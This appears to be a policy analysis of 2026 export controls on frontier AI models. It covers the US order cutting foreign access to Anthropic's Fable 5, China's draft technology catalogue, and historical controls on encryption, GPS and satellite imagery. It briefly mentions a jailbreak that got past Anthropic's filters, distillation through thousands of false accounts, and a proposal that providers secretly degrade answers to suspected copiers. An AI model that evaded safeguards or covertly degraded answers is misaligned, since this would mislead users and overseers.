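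Section 744.22(b) lets the government act quickly, but it concerns a short list of countries, among them China, Russia and Venezuela. The order applied to every foreign person, including Canadians. Mayer Brown found no precedent for applying the section that broadly. The government could answer that a ban on Chinese and Russian users alone would be easy to evade, since the distillation campaigns reached Claude through thousands of false accounts. That is a fair practical point, but people who can pose as Canadians could probably evade the broader ban by posing as Americans.

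Section 4817 has no such list of countries, but it may require more procedure. In Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four House members from both parties asked whether the department had completed the interagency consultation and public notice that, on their reading, the statute requires before officials identify an emerging technology. Kessler told the House committee that is-informed letters don't necessarily go through the interagency process that licences do. His answer addresses section 744.22(b) better than section 4817. It also shows that one department can impose a licence requirement by itself, although the State, Defense and Energy departments also review applications for the licence.

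Lawyers found the treatment of API use even more novel, because BIS had told cloud companies since 2009 that remote use was generally not an export. A deemed export requires a release. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that, as BIS explained in 2016, "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release because it reveals nothing. By that reasoning, a response from Fable 5 does not release the model.

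Commerce might argue that the risk of distillation makes access equivalent to a release. The *Harvard Law Review* essay responds with a comparison to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. The deemed-export rule expressly excludes object code, even though a skilled engineer can work back from it to something like the source code. This seems a good answer for an ordinary subscriber. It is less convincing for a company using 25,000 accounts to copy the model systematically, but the order didn't single out such companies.

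Rozenshtein suggests another basis for the restrictions, in which particular answers, such as those needed to develop software for cyberattacks, are the controlled technology. The government could then restrict dangerous answers, but it could justify a ban on all foreign access only by showing that Anthropic's filters failed to stop them. The legal question would again depend on the factual dispute about the jailbreak. However, Lutnick's letter named the two models and did not specify any category of answers.

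A court almost had to decide whether the order was lawful. Legion LegalTech, an American company, was building Fable 5 into software for drafting and managing legal cases, and its developers in Canada lost access. It sued in the federal court in Washington on 23 June to have the order cancelled, The Next Web (2026) reported. *Legion LegalTech v. United States* argued that the order exceeded the powers granted by both the Export Control Reform Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which exempts informational materials. Legion also invoked the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress for decisions of vast economic or political importance.

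Legion dropped the case after the government lifted the controls (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*), and no judge ruled on whether a prompt from abroad is an export. The next challenger may face the same problem, because an 18-day order can end long before a court reaches the legal question. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary route in Executive Order 14409.

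### A rule can be no finer than the provider's sorting

An AI provider usually knows a customer's email address, payment details and network address, none of which establishes nationality. A network address gives at best a location, so a provider relying on it would admit a German student in Boston and block an American on holiday in Rome. If Lutnick had restricted use from abroad instead of use by foreigners, Anthropic could probably have blocked foreign addresses that evening and kept most of its American customers, though some people abroad would have disguised their location.

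Business customers are harder to sort than individuals. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that the order could cover any internal tool or AI agent that passes a foreign employee's request to one of the models. Suppose an American hospital has built an assistant on Fable 5 for all its staff. Anthropic sees one customer with one API key. If one of the nurses is in the country on a work visa, her questions need a licence, but Anthropic can't tell from the traffic which questions are hers.

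A provider that must exclude every forbidden user has to cut off any group that might contain one, unless it can tell which members are forbidden. Suppose each employee has a 5% chance of being a foreign person, independently of the others. The chance that a firm of *n* people employs no foreign persons is 0.95^*n*, which is 36% for a firm of 20 and 0.6% for a firm of 100. Nearly every large American employer would have lost access, even if Anthropic had known which companies were American. On 12 June it had no reliable way to separate users by nationality, so it had to treat its entire user base as one group.

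Even a good nationality check will miss many people when a model has a very large user base. Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. If 100 million foreign users tried to pass as Americans and a check caught 99.9% of them, 100,000 would still get through, and serving each one might be an unlicensed export. A regulator that wants to cut off only foreign users therefore has to accept reasonable checks as a defence, or a cautious company will cut off everyone.

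### What a partial cut would have needed

Anthropic already had the beginnings of a system for verifying nationality in its photo ID checks. A contractor, Persona, collects and holds the documents, according to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*. Gizmodo's *Anthropic's New ID Checks for Claude Won't Save Fable 5* points out that the company had planned such checks well before the order. The privacy policy that provides for them took effect only on 8 July and left out business subscriptions, according to Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* (2026).

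Checking identity wouldn't have established users' nationality. Anthropic accepts driving licences, which foreign residents can also hold. A passport shows citizenship, but a Brazilian passport doesn't show whether its owner has a green card. To keep using the model, every American would have had to prove they weren't foreign by submitting a passport or residence documents. Persona, the verification vendor, would have held an enormous store of identity documents. ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* notes that the US Government Accountability Office regards such concentration of data with vendors as a systemic concern.

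Once the system was running, the check might take a user a few minutes, but people without the right papers would wait weeks to get them. Businesses would have to check their own staff and send Anthropic the results with each request, so they would need to rebuild many of their programs. Nationality checks on this scale would be very intrusive for a control that anyone with a borrowed American account could get around.

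**Tiers by organisation.** On 26 June, Lutnick exempted the foreign employees of listed organisations. Anthropic could then check its account records to see whether an account belonged to a listed organisation, instead of having to determine whether the user was foreign, which it couldn't do. The exemption also returned to older practice. In *Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026), Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, said the Biden administration had generally exempted its controls on emerging technology from the deemed-export rule because of the effect on American businesses.

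Individuals give up little privacy under this arrangement because their employer vouches for them, although the government learns which organisations use the model. Most of the delay comes from agreeing on the list. Anthropic already knew which organisations had Mythos 5, so if Lutnick's first letter had exempted the American ones and their staff, those defenders need not have lost two weeks. The arrangement does nothing for the public. Legion, a small company with no critical infrastructure to defend, would have had a weak case for being on the list.

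Anthropic could have switched off one capability while it prepared a precise fix. The reported problem concerned cybersecurity, and Fable 5 already sent some requests on that subject to a weaker model. Anthropic could have widened that filter to catch everything that looked like security work, and perhaps all programming. Nobody would have had to prove their nationality, and Legion could have kept drafting legal documents. Users would have lost little privacy, because Anthropic's classifiers already screened requests and the company kept Fable 5 data for 30 days.

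A crude block of this kind might have taken hours, while training and testing the improved classifier and agreeing on it with the government took more than two weeks. But officials would have had to trust a wider filter just after learning that someone had got past a narrower one. According to Sacks, Anthropic had also turned down a request to fix the flaw, so the government may have needed the power to order a fix.

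This option still suited the danger far better than a nationality test. An American criminal could use a jailbreak as easily as a foreign spy could, yet the order didn't bar Americans from using the unrepaired model. They lost access only because Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality.

Rasser proposes that Congress create graded remedies. A narrow jailbreak would lead to a repair and monitoring, and a moderate increase in the potential for misuse would lead to narrower access and better logging. The law would allow temporary restrictions if users could bypass the safeguards on a high-risk ability, and an emergency order only for an acute threat. A review agency would check an urgent claim within 72 hours and issue written findings within 30 days.

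Such a scheme needs an agreed way to judge how severe a jailbreak is. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. On Anthropic's evidence, the June jailbreak would score low on added ability and on the number of kinds of attack. The company has an interest in low scores, so the government or an independent evaluator would have to do the scoring.

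### What the new classifier cost ordinary users

Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It also blocks more harmless requests than before, especially in routine coding and debugging. Fable 5 tells the user when this happens, but the answer still comes from the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Users had already complained that the original filters were too broad.

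Most of the people a filter like this stops are probably innocent. Suppose 1,000 of every million coding requests use the forbidden technique, and the filter catches 99% of those but also wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. It would then block 990 bad requests and 9,990 harmless ones, so about ten in eleven blocked requests would be harmless. Anthropic did not give the new classifier's error rate, but said it would keep refining the classifier to reduce mistakes.

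Subscribers also lost some of what they had paid for. They were promised two weeks with Fable 5 but got less than four days before the shutdown, and then a week in which they could spend up to half of their weekly usage allowance on the model. After 7 July they had to buy credits to use it.

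## How does China's draft separate using a model from possessing it?

Four months after the US order against Anthropic, China proposed export controls that would leave foreigners free to use its models online but require a licence for many transfers of the models themselves. The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and the Ministry of Science and Technology published the proposal on 16 October 2026 as Announcement No. 48, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026). The proposal would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. The ministries also ordered companies to register certain exports in the meantime.

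### A draft catalogue and a duty already in force

The additions to the catalogue are still a draft. Comments closed on 15 November, and no final version seems to have appeared by early December. In December 2022, MOFCOM's *关于《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》修订公开征求意见的通知* (2022) proposed seven new entries for an earlier revision. According to 段, 鲁 and colleagues (2024), in *因时而变*, the final catalogue of December 2023 had only four, and the ministry had narrowed some entries on advanced technology after hearing from industry. The AI thresholds could change in the same way.

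Companies have had to register since 16 October, and the requirement lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. A company must register before it transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or lets a foreign party gain ownership or control of it. MOFCOM can add other cases by notice, and exports already under way must also be registered. Each company decides for itself whether its technology is on the list, then reports the recipient, the destination, the intended use and the expected price.

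Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) points out that registration is not a licence. Registration also appears to be quick. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that on 22 October, six days after the announcement, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV said DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to publish models openly and license them overseas. Because a company that publishes weights can't name everyone who will download them, the ministry mostly learns from the form which open models are about to be released.

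### Which models need a licence?

According to MOFCOM's answers to reporters, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), the draft would prohibit companies from exporting 14 of the 40 technologies and restrict the other 26, which they could export only with a licence. The prohibited AI technologies include AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code. 华尔街见闻's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026) lists two more: large models trained on China's "core data" and then offered as a service, and high-performance agents built mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work.

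The restricted list covers AI-assisted searches for software flaws, advanced agents, some chip designs and the technology behind clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips. It also covers the largest models. By Token Runner's item-by-item reading of the annex, a large model is restricted if it meets any one of three tests:

- its training took at least 10²⁶ operations, the same figure as in the US code for weights that BIS removed in November;
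- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the world's top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export.

The draft also restricts a model of any size if its maker trained it on "important data", a less sensitive class than core data, and then offers it as a service.

The parameter test covers models that the compute test misses, because many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. A hypothetical model might have 2.4 trillion parameters but use only 60 billion for each token. Training it on 30 trillion tokens would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly a ninth of the compute threshold, but it would still be restricted because of its size. Its maker could avoid the parameter test by building a model with 1.9 trillion parameters instead, which might be almost as good.

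The ministry names no models. According to the Chinese magazine 南风窗 (*跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, 2026), Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 have more than 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion but ranks in the top ten. Since DeepSeek has already published its full weights, the magazine expects the new rules to have no real effect on it, or on the open versions of Kimi and Qwen. ERNIE 5.0 is closed, so it has no such exemption.

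### What a ranking does to predictability

A developer can estimate a model's training compute and count its parameters before training starts, but it can't know the model's rank until the model is finished, and the rank then depends on what competitors release. So a company that signs a contract in March to install a model in a foreign bank in June won't know in March whether it needs a licence.

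The annex's phrase "mainstream public evaluations" also leaves open which rankings count. Suppose five do, and a model independently has a 20% chance of reaching the top ten on each. The model has a 67% chance of being restricted if one appearance is enough, but only a 0.03% chance if it has to appear on all five. Real rankings overlap more than this, which narrows the gap, but the ministry would still need to publish a list of the rankings that count. It would also need to decide whether three versions of one model take up three of the ten places.

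Companies could respond by keeping good models off public rankings until after they have exported them. Foreign customers and the ministry would then have less information about those models.

The ranking test has an advantage over a fixed number because it adjusts as the technology improves. A model in eighth place leaves the top ten when three better ones appear, and its maker can then export it without waiting for officials to amend the catalogue. But meeting any one test is enough to restrict a model, so this helps only models below both fixed thresholds. The imaginary model would remain restricted even if it fell to fiftieth place. The US code handled this better, because it stopped restricting a closed model once a published model was equally capable.

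MOFCOM promises to remove technologies from the catalogue as they become outdated, but its record gives some reason for doubt. Chinese scholars call the management of the catalogue "weak", opaque and slow in research described by Trivium China (2026).

Rank is also a poor guide to what foreigners could get elsewhere, because the test ignores whether the higher-ranked models are open or closed. A foreign bank that wants weights on its own servers may have no equivalent to download if the nine models above a Chinese model are all closed American ones. If several of the nine are open, refusing the bank a licence achieves almost nothing.

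### One model, seven routes abroad

MOFCOM says the central question is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside it. The table applies this question to the imaginary 2.4-trillion-parameter model, assuming its maker has not yet published the weights and did not train it on core or important data.

| Route | What the maker must do now | What it would have to do under the draft |
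|---|---|---|
| Foreigners use the model through an API, a website, an app or hosted software | Nothing | Nothing, if the servers are in China |
| A light version runs on customers' own devices | Probably nothing | Nothing |
| The maker runs the model in its own data centre in Singapore | Register if it licenses the model to a foreign subsidiary | Apply for a licence, which may be automatic |
| The maker installs the model on a foreign bank's servers | Register | Apply for an ordinary licence |
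| The maker publishes the weights | Register | Apply for a licence, which may be automatic |
| A foreign bank installs weights that are already public | Nothing | Nothing |
| The maker sells the rights to the model to a foreign company | Register | Apply for an ordinary licence |

The first row is harder to apply when a company runs its model abroad. Companies with European customers often want computers nearby so that answers arrive faster. Answering those customers' requests wouldn't be an export, but sending the weights to a European data centre first would be. The ministry mentions easier treatment for a company's "own" overseas cloud and for computing centres that Chinese companies build and operate themselves. This suits Alibaba, which runs data centres abroad, better than a start-up that rents computers from Amazon. The final text should state whether a rented server counts as a company's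 own cloud.

Light on-device use is the only case in which the ministry doesn't treat giving customers a model file as exporting a large model. At half a byte per parameter, the full model would fill 1.2 terabytes, far more than a phone can hold, while a version with 4 billion parameters would fill 2 gigabytes. The exemption makes sense for the small version, which has lost much of the original's ability. But the ministry doesn't define "light" in its answers, so a company could argue that a compressed model on a powerful office workstation qualifies.

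The exemption for online use also refers only to *restricted* models, so it wouldn't cover a company that trained a model on core data and let foreigners query it from abroad. The ministry's central question suggests this would be allowed, because no weights would leave China. But the ban describes models trained on core data "and then offered as a service", which suggests that officials worry about what the answers might reveal, so a cautious company would block foreign users.

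The US Commerce Department's June letter to Anthropic was nearly the reverse of this arrangement. It required a licence before a foreign person could send Fable 5 a prompt, while US export rules don't restrict published weights. China's draft would require at least an automatic licence to publish weights but would not restrict prompts. The US approach at least addresses foreigners who use a jailbreak to get help with an attack, which the Chinese draft does not do for any model online. The Chinese approach doesn't burden the millions of users who only want answers, and companies can comply without checking anyone's nationality. Its weak point is distillation, because the draft doesn't limit the volume of API use and would not treat any part of the copying as an export.

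### How light is an automatic licence?

MOFCOM describes the automatic licence for open-source releases as 即报即出, roughly "report it and it can go". If officials keep to that, publishing a restricted model would require little more than filing a form, and the draft would barely limit who can possess Chinese weights.

A maker could also easily get around an ordinary licence by publishing its model. If the ministry refused to let it install the model at a foreign bank, the maker could get an automatic licence to publish the weights, and the bank could then download them, since public technology is outside the controls. The US code for weights had the same fault, as the São Paulo hospital example showed. In China the ordinary licence would therefore matter mainly to companies that earn money by keeping their weights secret. Some of them might publish instead, which would suit the ministry's stated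 aim of encouraging open source.

Even with an automatic licence, officials would know about each release beforehand, and companies would already be used to asking for permission. If officials later wanted to stop a particular model, they could remove open-source releases from the list of easy cases without designing a new system. A Chinese developer planning a release for 2027 has to take that possibility into account, as does a foreign company that builds products expecting free updates, although neither can lose the versions that are already public.

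The draft is least clear about cyber ability. It prohibits exporting technology for AI-driven malicious code and restricts exports of technology for AI-assisted searches for flaws. Zhipu's GLM-5.3, a general model, can turn security fixes into working attacks. If officials decided that the prohibition covers general models with this ability, their makers presumably couldn't publish them, even under an automatic licence. If they decided that it covers only specialised tools, a general model's most dangerous ability would face the lightest controls. MOFCOM says most entries have specific technical thresholds, but it doesn't explain in its answers how the prohibition applies to general models.

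### From the July proposals to the October draft

The draft is milder than the ideas that leaked in the summer. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* describes closed-door talks, led by MOFCOM, that began in June. The three-level scheme reported in July came from an unofficial proposal by legal scholars, with options ranging from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) says Reuters reported in July that officials had discussed restricting overseas access to the most advanced models, including unreleased ones. In the Financial Times account mentioned earlier, quoted in OODA Loop's *china weighs tighter export controls on ai models and chips*, foreigners could have lost the ability to download models but kept online use.

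The July scheme would have sorted models by capability and kept the most capable ones in China. The October draft uses capability only to decide whether a model is restricted. The rules for a restricted model then depend on how it reaches the foreign user, and even China's most capable model could go abroad through an API or as an open release. Only a narrower group of models would have to stay in China, which the ministry defines by sensitive data, military or government purpose, or use in attacks.

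The Financial Times version would have separated use from possession more cleanly. It would also have taken away much of Chinese companies' appeal abroad, which rests partly on models that customers can download and adapt. MOFCOM says it consulted the main companies before publishing the draft, and they probably asked for the open-source exception.

### Why did Beijing act?

MOFCOM gives safety as its first reason. It warns that tools for generating malicious code could help attackers get into critical infrastructure, defence and government systems, and that criminals or other non-state groups might obtain them. It also wants AI to stay under human control. The ministry calls the revision routine, says other major economies have similar controls, and denies aiming at any country. These reasons explain the prohibited list well but the entry for large models less well, since someone who wants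 help with an attack can use a restricted model online.

南风窗 credits a failed company sale with pushing the government towards formal rules. The maker of Manus, an AI agent developed in China, moved its headquarters and main staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025, and that December the US company Meta announced that it would buy the business for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Chinese authorities began investigating within two weeks and prohibited the purchase in April 2026. In August Manus announced that the sale was off and that it was operating independently again. 南风窗 reads the new policy as putting "technology sovereignty" first. The registration duty fits this reading closely, because a change of foreign owner or controller triggers it even if no file crosses the border. Ting Peng, a trade lawyer cited in China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026),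 notes that registration could affect investments and corporate deals as well as ordinary technology transfers.

Others connect the draft with the rivalry between China and the United States. According to China Money Network's summary, Wendy Cutler, a former US trade negotiator, cautioned that the draft showed how fragile the two countries' trade truce was, and that Washington might retaliate. RSIS (2026), a Singapore school of international studies, argues that China built its export controls partly for retaliation. It cites Article 48 of the Export Control Law, which allows "reciprocal measures" against countries that abuse such controls. This is weaker evidence about the draft because the technology catalogue belongs to a separate system under the Foreign Trade Law, as the law firm Han Kun explains in 刘, 蒋 and colleagues' *AI 企业出海（三）* (2026). The systems overlap, however, because MOFCOM's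 *关于公布《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》的公告* (2023) places any dual-use technology in the catalogue under export control as well.

Retaliation also fits poorly with the exemption for API use, since American companies such as Airbnb could keep buying API access. A government that wanted to hurt American customers quickly would have started by restricting the services they use every day. Leonhard Xu of the Berlin consultancy Sinolytics stresses that a control is not usually a ban, China Money Network reports.

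MOFCOM could still favour some countries over others. The draft's thresholds and routes apply to every destination, whereas the US rules divide countries into groups. But MOFCOM promises "more convenience and support" for technology exports needed for cooperation among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body that China proposed in 2025. If that support included faster licences for installing closed models, a government agency in a member state could hold a Chinese model on its own servers while one in a non-member state had to use the same model online.

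## Did earlier controls by degree hold?

Three older cases can show whether limiting access to a technology by degree works, which the US code for model weights and China's catalogue cannot, because nobody enforced the first and the second is still a draft. In the 1990s the United States let foreigners buy encryption software and let civilians everywhere use satellite navigation and satellite images, but often only in worse versions than it could have supplied. The main limits on encryption and navigation ended in 2000, while those on images lasted longer.

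### Encryption and the 40-bit limit

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A key is a string of bits (zeros and ones), so there are 2^*n* possible keys of *n* bits. If there is no shortcut for breaking the encryption, an attacker has to try half of the possible keys, on average, to find the right one.

During the Cold War, US law treated nearly all encryption as a munition, and exporters needed a separate licence for each named customer. In 1992, the NSA, the Commerce Department and the software company RSA Data Security agreed on faster approval for products that used approved methods with keys of at most 40 bits (Diffie and Landau, 2005, *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*).

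A 40-bit key was already weak. In *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security* (1996), Blaze, Diffie and colleagues calculated how long attackers with different budgets would need to find a key. The last row of the table extends their figures to 128 bits.

| Key length | Possible keys | Average time with $10,000 of ordinary chips | Average time with $10 million of custom chips |
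|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10¹² | 12 minutes | 0.005 seconds |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 1.5 years | 6 minutes |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 7 × 10²¹ years | 5 × 10¹⁶ years |

Each extra bit doubles the work, so a 128-bit key takes 2⁸⁸ times as long to find as a 40-bit one. Even the $10 million machine would need more than three million times the age of the universe to find a 128-bit key. An attacker needed almost no money to find a 40-bit key. Two French graduate students found one in a few days on their school's idle computers.

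The limit also became harsher every year, even though the law didn't change. By the rule of thumb that Blaze and colleagues use, the computing power available for a given price doubles every 18 months, so each extra bit protects a message for another 18 months. A 56-bit key lasts 24 years longer than a 40-bit one, and a 128-bit key 132 years longer. Strong encryption also cost hardly more to run than weak encryption, so customers had no reason to accept weak encryption if they could get strong.

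The government relaxed its export controls in steps, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*. In October 1996 it allowed 56-bit exports if the maker promised to develop a key recovery system within two years. Such a system lets someone other than the users, such as the police, obtain the key. In 1998 the government dropped that condition and allowed stronger encryption for banks, insurers, medical users and online merchants in many countries. This was an early version of access tiers, in which a foreign hospital could get 128-bit encryption but a carmaker in the same city often couldn't.

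On 14 January 2000, the United States stopped restricting most encryption exports by key length. *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), a rule from the Bureau of Export Administration (now BIS), let companies export encryption with keys of any length to non-government users, generally after a technical review. Foreign governments could buy widely sold "retail" products, but other sales to them still needed a licence. The United States kept its embargo on seven states it accused of supporting terrorism.

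### How much did foreign products matter?

By 1999 foreign customers had many alternatives to US encryption products. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) counted 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States, 149 more than in December 1997. At least 167 of them used methods stronger than the 56-bit US standard. Americans for Computer Privacy, a group that campaigned against the controls, paid for part of the survey. The number of products is also weak evidence of how many people used them.

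Better evidence of commercial harm comes from Brokat, a German company that a US advisory committee described in 1998. It entered internet banking by offering stronger encryption than German banks could get in Netscape or Microsoft browsers. Within about four years it had half the European market, although encryption brought in at most a tenth of its revenue. Because of the limit on encryption, American companies had also lost sales of the products sold with it.

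Officials knew about the foreign competition and had decided it shouldn't limit the controls. President Clinton's 1996 order on encryption said exports could do harm "even where comparable products are or appear to be available" abroad, and exempted encryption controls from the parts of export law that deal with foreign availability. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2000 Foreign Policy Report* (2000) still judged the controls effective because only a few, mostly friendly countries could make highly sophisticated encryption.

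According to the same report, the government received 1,749 licence applications in fiscal 1999, of which it approved 1,517, denied 20 and returned 212 without a decision. A denial rate of about 1% suggests that by then the system mostly caused delay, though companies presumably didn't apply for exports they expected the government to refuse.

Diffie and Landau give several other reasons why the controls collapsed. The internet made encryption necessary for ordinary business. Open-source software let foreign programmers add strong encryption to American programs themselves. When a grand jury investigated Philip Zimmermann over his email encryption program PGP, MIT Press printed the program's code as a book, and the government didn't challenge it. A federal appeals court then ruled that the government couldn't require a licence to publish encryption code, although it later withdrew the opinion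 for a rehearing that never took place. In Congress, a bill to loosen the controls had passed five House committees when the administration announced that it would change the rules itself.

The 40-bit limit applied only to exports, but it also weakened encryption in the United States. American computer companies typically made over half their sales abroad and didn't want to build two versions of each product, so Americans often got the weak version too. Diffie and Landau think the government came to value this effect at least as much as the effect on foreigners. They conclude that export controls held back encryption for forty of their fifty years. For most of those forty years, though, almost all the customers for encryption were governments and armies. The 40-bit limit had to work in a mass market, and it lasted less than eight years.

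### The weak modes that outlived the rule

In the early 1990s Netscape designed SSL, the system that first protected web connections. American servers had to work with both domestic browsers, which had strong encryption, and exported ones, which had weak encryption, so the browser and server began each connection by agreeing on a method that both supported. The "export-grade" methods used a public key of at most 512 bits. Public keys are longer than the keys in the table because attackers can break them with mathematical shortcuts instead of trying every possible key. After 2000 nobody had to offer the export-grade methods, but they stayed in the software.

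In March 2015 researchers showed how to force modern users back onto export-grade encryption, in an attack called FREAK. Green's *Attack of the week* (2015) explains the steps. An attacker who controlled part of the network changed the browser's request for normal encryption into a request for export-grade encryption. The server sent back a 512-bit key, which many browsers accepted because of a bug. The attacker could then break the key and read and alter the traffic. Breaking a key took about seven and a half hours and $104 of rented computing. Many servers used the same weak key until somebody restarted them, so breaking one key could expose many users.

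Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) scanned the internet daily and found that 36.7% of the servers whose certificates browsers trusted were at risk at first, including the NSA's public website. Within about a week the figure had fallen to 6.5%. In May, Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2015) published a related attack, Logjam, which affected all modern browsers because it exploited a flaw in the protocol itself. It threatened 8.4% of the million most popular web domains. Most servers with the export-grade mode shared one large prime number, so the researchers could do the hardest part of the calculation once and reuse it against 80% of those servers.

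The export rules were partly to blame, along with the programmers who introduced the flaws and failed to remove the old modes, because nobody would have built a 512-bit mode without the rules. American users with strong browsers were at risk in 2015 because their software could still switch to the weak encryption meant for foreigners in the 1990s. The proposal that AI companies secretly give worse answers to suspected copiers carries a similar danger, because an attacker who could make a hospital's account look like a copier's could make the answers its doctors rely on worse.

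### GPS and the deliberate error

A receiver for the US Global Positioning System (GPS) calculates its position from the time that signals from several satellites take to arrive. From 25 March 1990, the US military added a changing error to the civilian signal, a practice called Selective Availability. Military receivers could remove the error. Civilian receivers were accurate only to within about 100 metres 95% of the time, according to *GPS SA Event Talking Points*, a US government briefing note.

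The error changed in a way that kept users from averaging it out quickly enough to guide a missile, but a surveyor could wait long enough to do so. Suppose a stationary receiver gets an independent error every five minutes. Averaging *n* readings divides the typical error by √*n*. After an hour, the receiver has 12 readings and an error of about 29 metres. After a day, it has 288 readings and an error of about 6 metres.

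Correction services removed even that delay. A differential GPS station has a receiver at a known position. If a satellite's signal makes it seem 70 metres too far away, the station broadcasts that error and nearby receivers subtract it. This worked because the deliberate error was almost the same for everyone in the area. Ordinary ships and aircraft could use the corrections while moving, and nobody had to break the military code. The US Coast Guard ran such a network for shipping, removing an error that another part of the government had added.

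The control was meant to deny accurate positions to an enemy, but it also hindered the American military. Many American troops carried civilian receivers during the build-up to the Gulf War, the largest American war fought while the control existed. The government therefore set the error to zero in September 1990 and restored it on 1 July 1991, after the war.

A presidential directive of 1996 planned to end Selective Availability by 2006. Clinton ended it at midnight on 1 May 2000 and promised civilians up to ten times better accuracy (*Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals*, 2000). Via Satellite's *President Ends GPS Selective Availability* (2000) gave the expected error as 12 metres, 95% of the time.

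The White House's *Improving the Civilian Global Positioning System (GPS)* (2000) gave the official reason for ending Selective Availability, the deliberate error in the civilian GPS signal, as the signal's value to civil and commercial users. Aviation Today's *The Real Reason Selective Availability Was Turned Off* (2000) collected rival theories, including that the decision was meant to help Vice President Al Gore's presidential campaign. This Day in Tech History's *GPS Gets Less Selective* credits a new military method of denying GPS to hostile forces in one area without affecting it elsewhere. This seems to explain the timing best, because the signal's civilian value had been growing for years, whereas a way to deny GPS locally would have made the worldwide error unnecessary.

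Businesses still had to consider that a later president might switch the GPS error back on. In September 2007 the government decided to buy its next generation of GPS satellites without the feature that could add it. *Selective Availability*, an official US account, says this made the 2000 decision to switch it off permanent and removed a source of uncertainty for users.

### Satellite images

The main measure of a satellite image's sharpness is ground sample distance, the width of ground each pixel covers. A smaller distance gives a sharper image. Private American companies need a federal licence to operate imaging satellites, and for years the government used licence conditions to limit what they could sell.

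Cole (2001), in *Space*, reports that the government licensed the company Space Imaging to sell half-metre images, twice as sharp as its existing ones. The only condition was a 24-hour delay between taking an image and delivering it, so that an enemy couldn't use it to target American forces in near real time. A ship at 20 knots can travel almost 900 kilometres in 24 hours, while a mapmaker loses very little by waiting a day. The delay didn't protect buildings, and it inconvenienced people such as rescue workers who needed fresh images. Even so, it was better targeted than the limits on encryption or GPS, because it made the images much less useful for the dangerous purpose but only slightly less useful for most harmless ones.

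Other licence conditions capped sharpness directly. NOAA, the US oceans and weather agency, handles these licences. Its *Private Remote Sensing System License Summary* (2006) lists a 2006 licence that allowed the company GeoEye to collect black-and-white images for sale at a resolution of 0.5 metres, and multispectral images, which record several bands of colour, at 2 metres.

In 1996 Congress set a separate limit for images of Israel. The Kyl-Bingaman Amendment permits licences for these images only if they are no more detailed than those available from commercial sources, which officials took to mean foreign sources. Brothers (2020) told a federal advisory committee that the limit had been 2 metres since 1998. An analyst told NPR (2023) that the law gives no comparable protection to American territory.

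The Israeli limit is designed to adjust to the market, much like the floating threshold in the US code for model weights. Such a threshold moves only when officials declare that the market has changed, and for the Israeli limit that took 22 years. In July 2020 the U.S. Department of Commerce's *New Limits on Satellite Imaging of Israel* announced that foreign companies readily and consistently sold images of Israel at 0.4 metres, and lowered the limit from 2 metres to match. A parked car covers about two pixels at 2 metres and about 50 at 0.4 metres. France's Pléiades satellites had been producing half-metre images since about 2012, so the official finding may have come eight years late.

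### The 2020 licensing rules

In May 2020 the government built foreign availability into the whole system. NOAA's *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020) sorts satellites into three tiers by what rivals sell:

- If foreign companies already offer substantially the same data, the licence carries the fewest conditions.
- If only other American companies offer it, the government can also order temporary limits on imaging, for example during a war.
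- If nobody offers it, the government can add further conditions, but these normally expire after a year and can't last more than three.

The expiry date rightly puts the burden on officials. A company with a new ability accepts some restrictions at first, and officials have to act if they want to keep them. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Releases New Regulations to Support U.S. Leadership*, the rules also removed most operating limits, including those on resolution, and stopped the government from adding conditions after issuing a licence. Viventine's *NOAA Remote Sensing License* reports that applications often took more than a year under the old rules.

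In August 2023 NOAA lifted all the remaining limits on resolution except the one for Israel, an executive at the satellite company Umbra told Payload. Two months later, when Hamas attacked Israel and war followed, American companies still couldn't publish their sharpest images of the country.

### Why the controls ended

| Control | Limit | How long | What undermined it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption exports | 40-bit keys, later 56-bit for most customers | 1992–2000 | Civilian demand, foreign products and open-source code |
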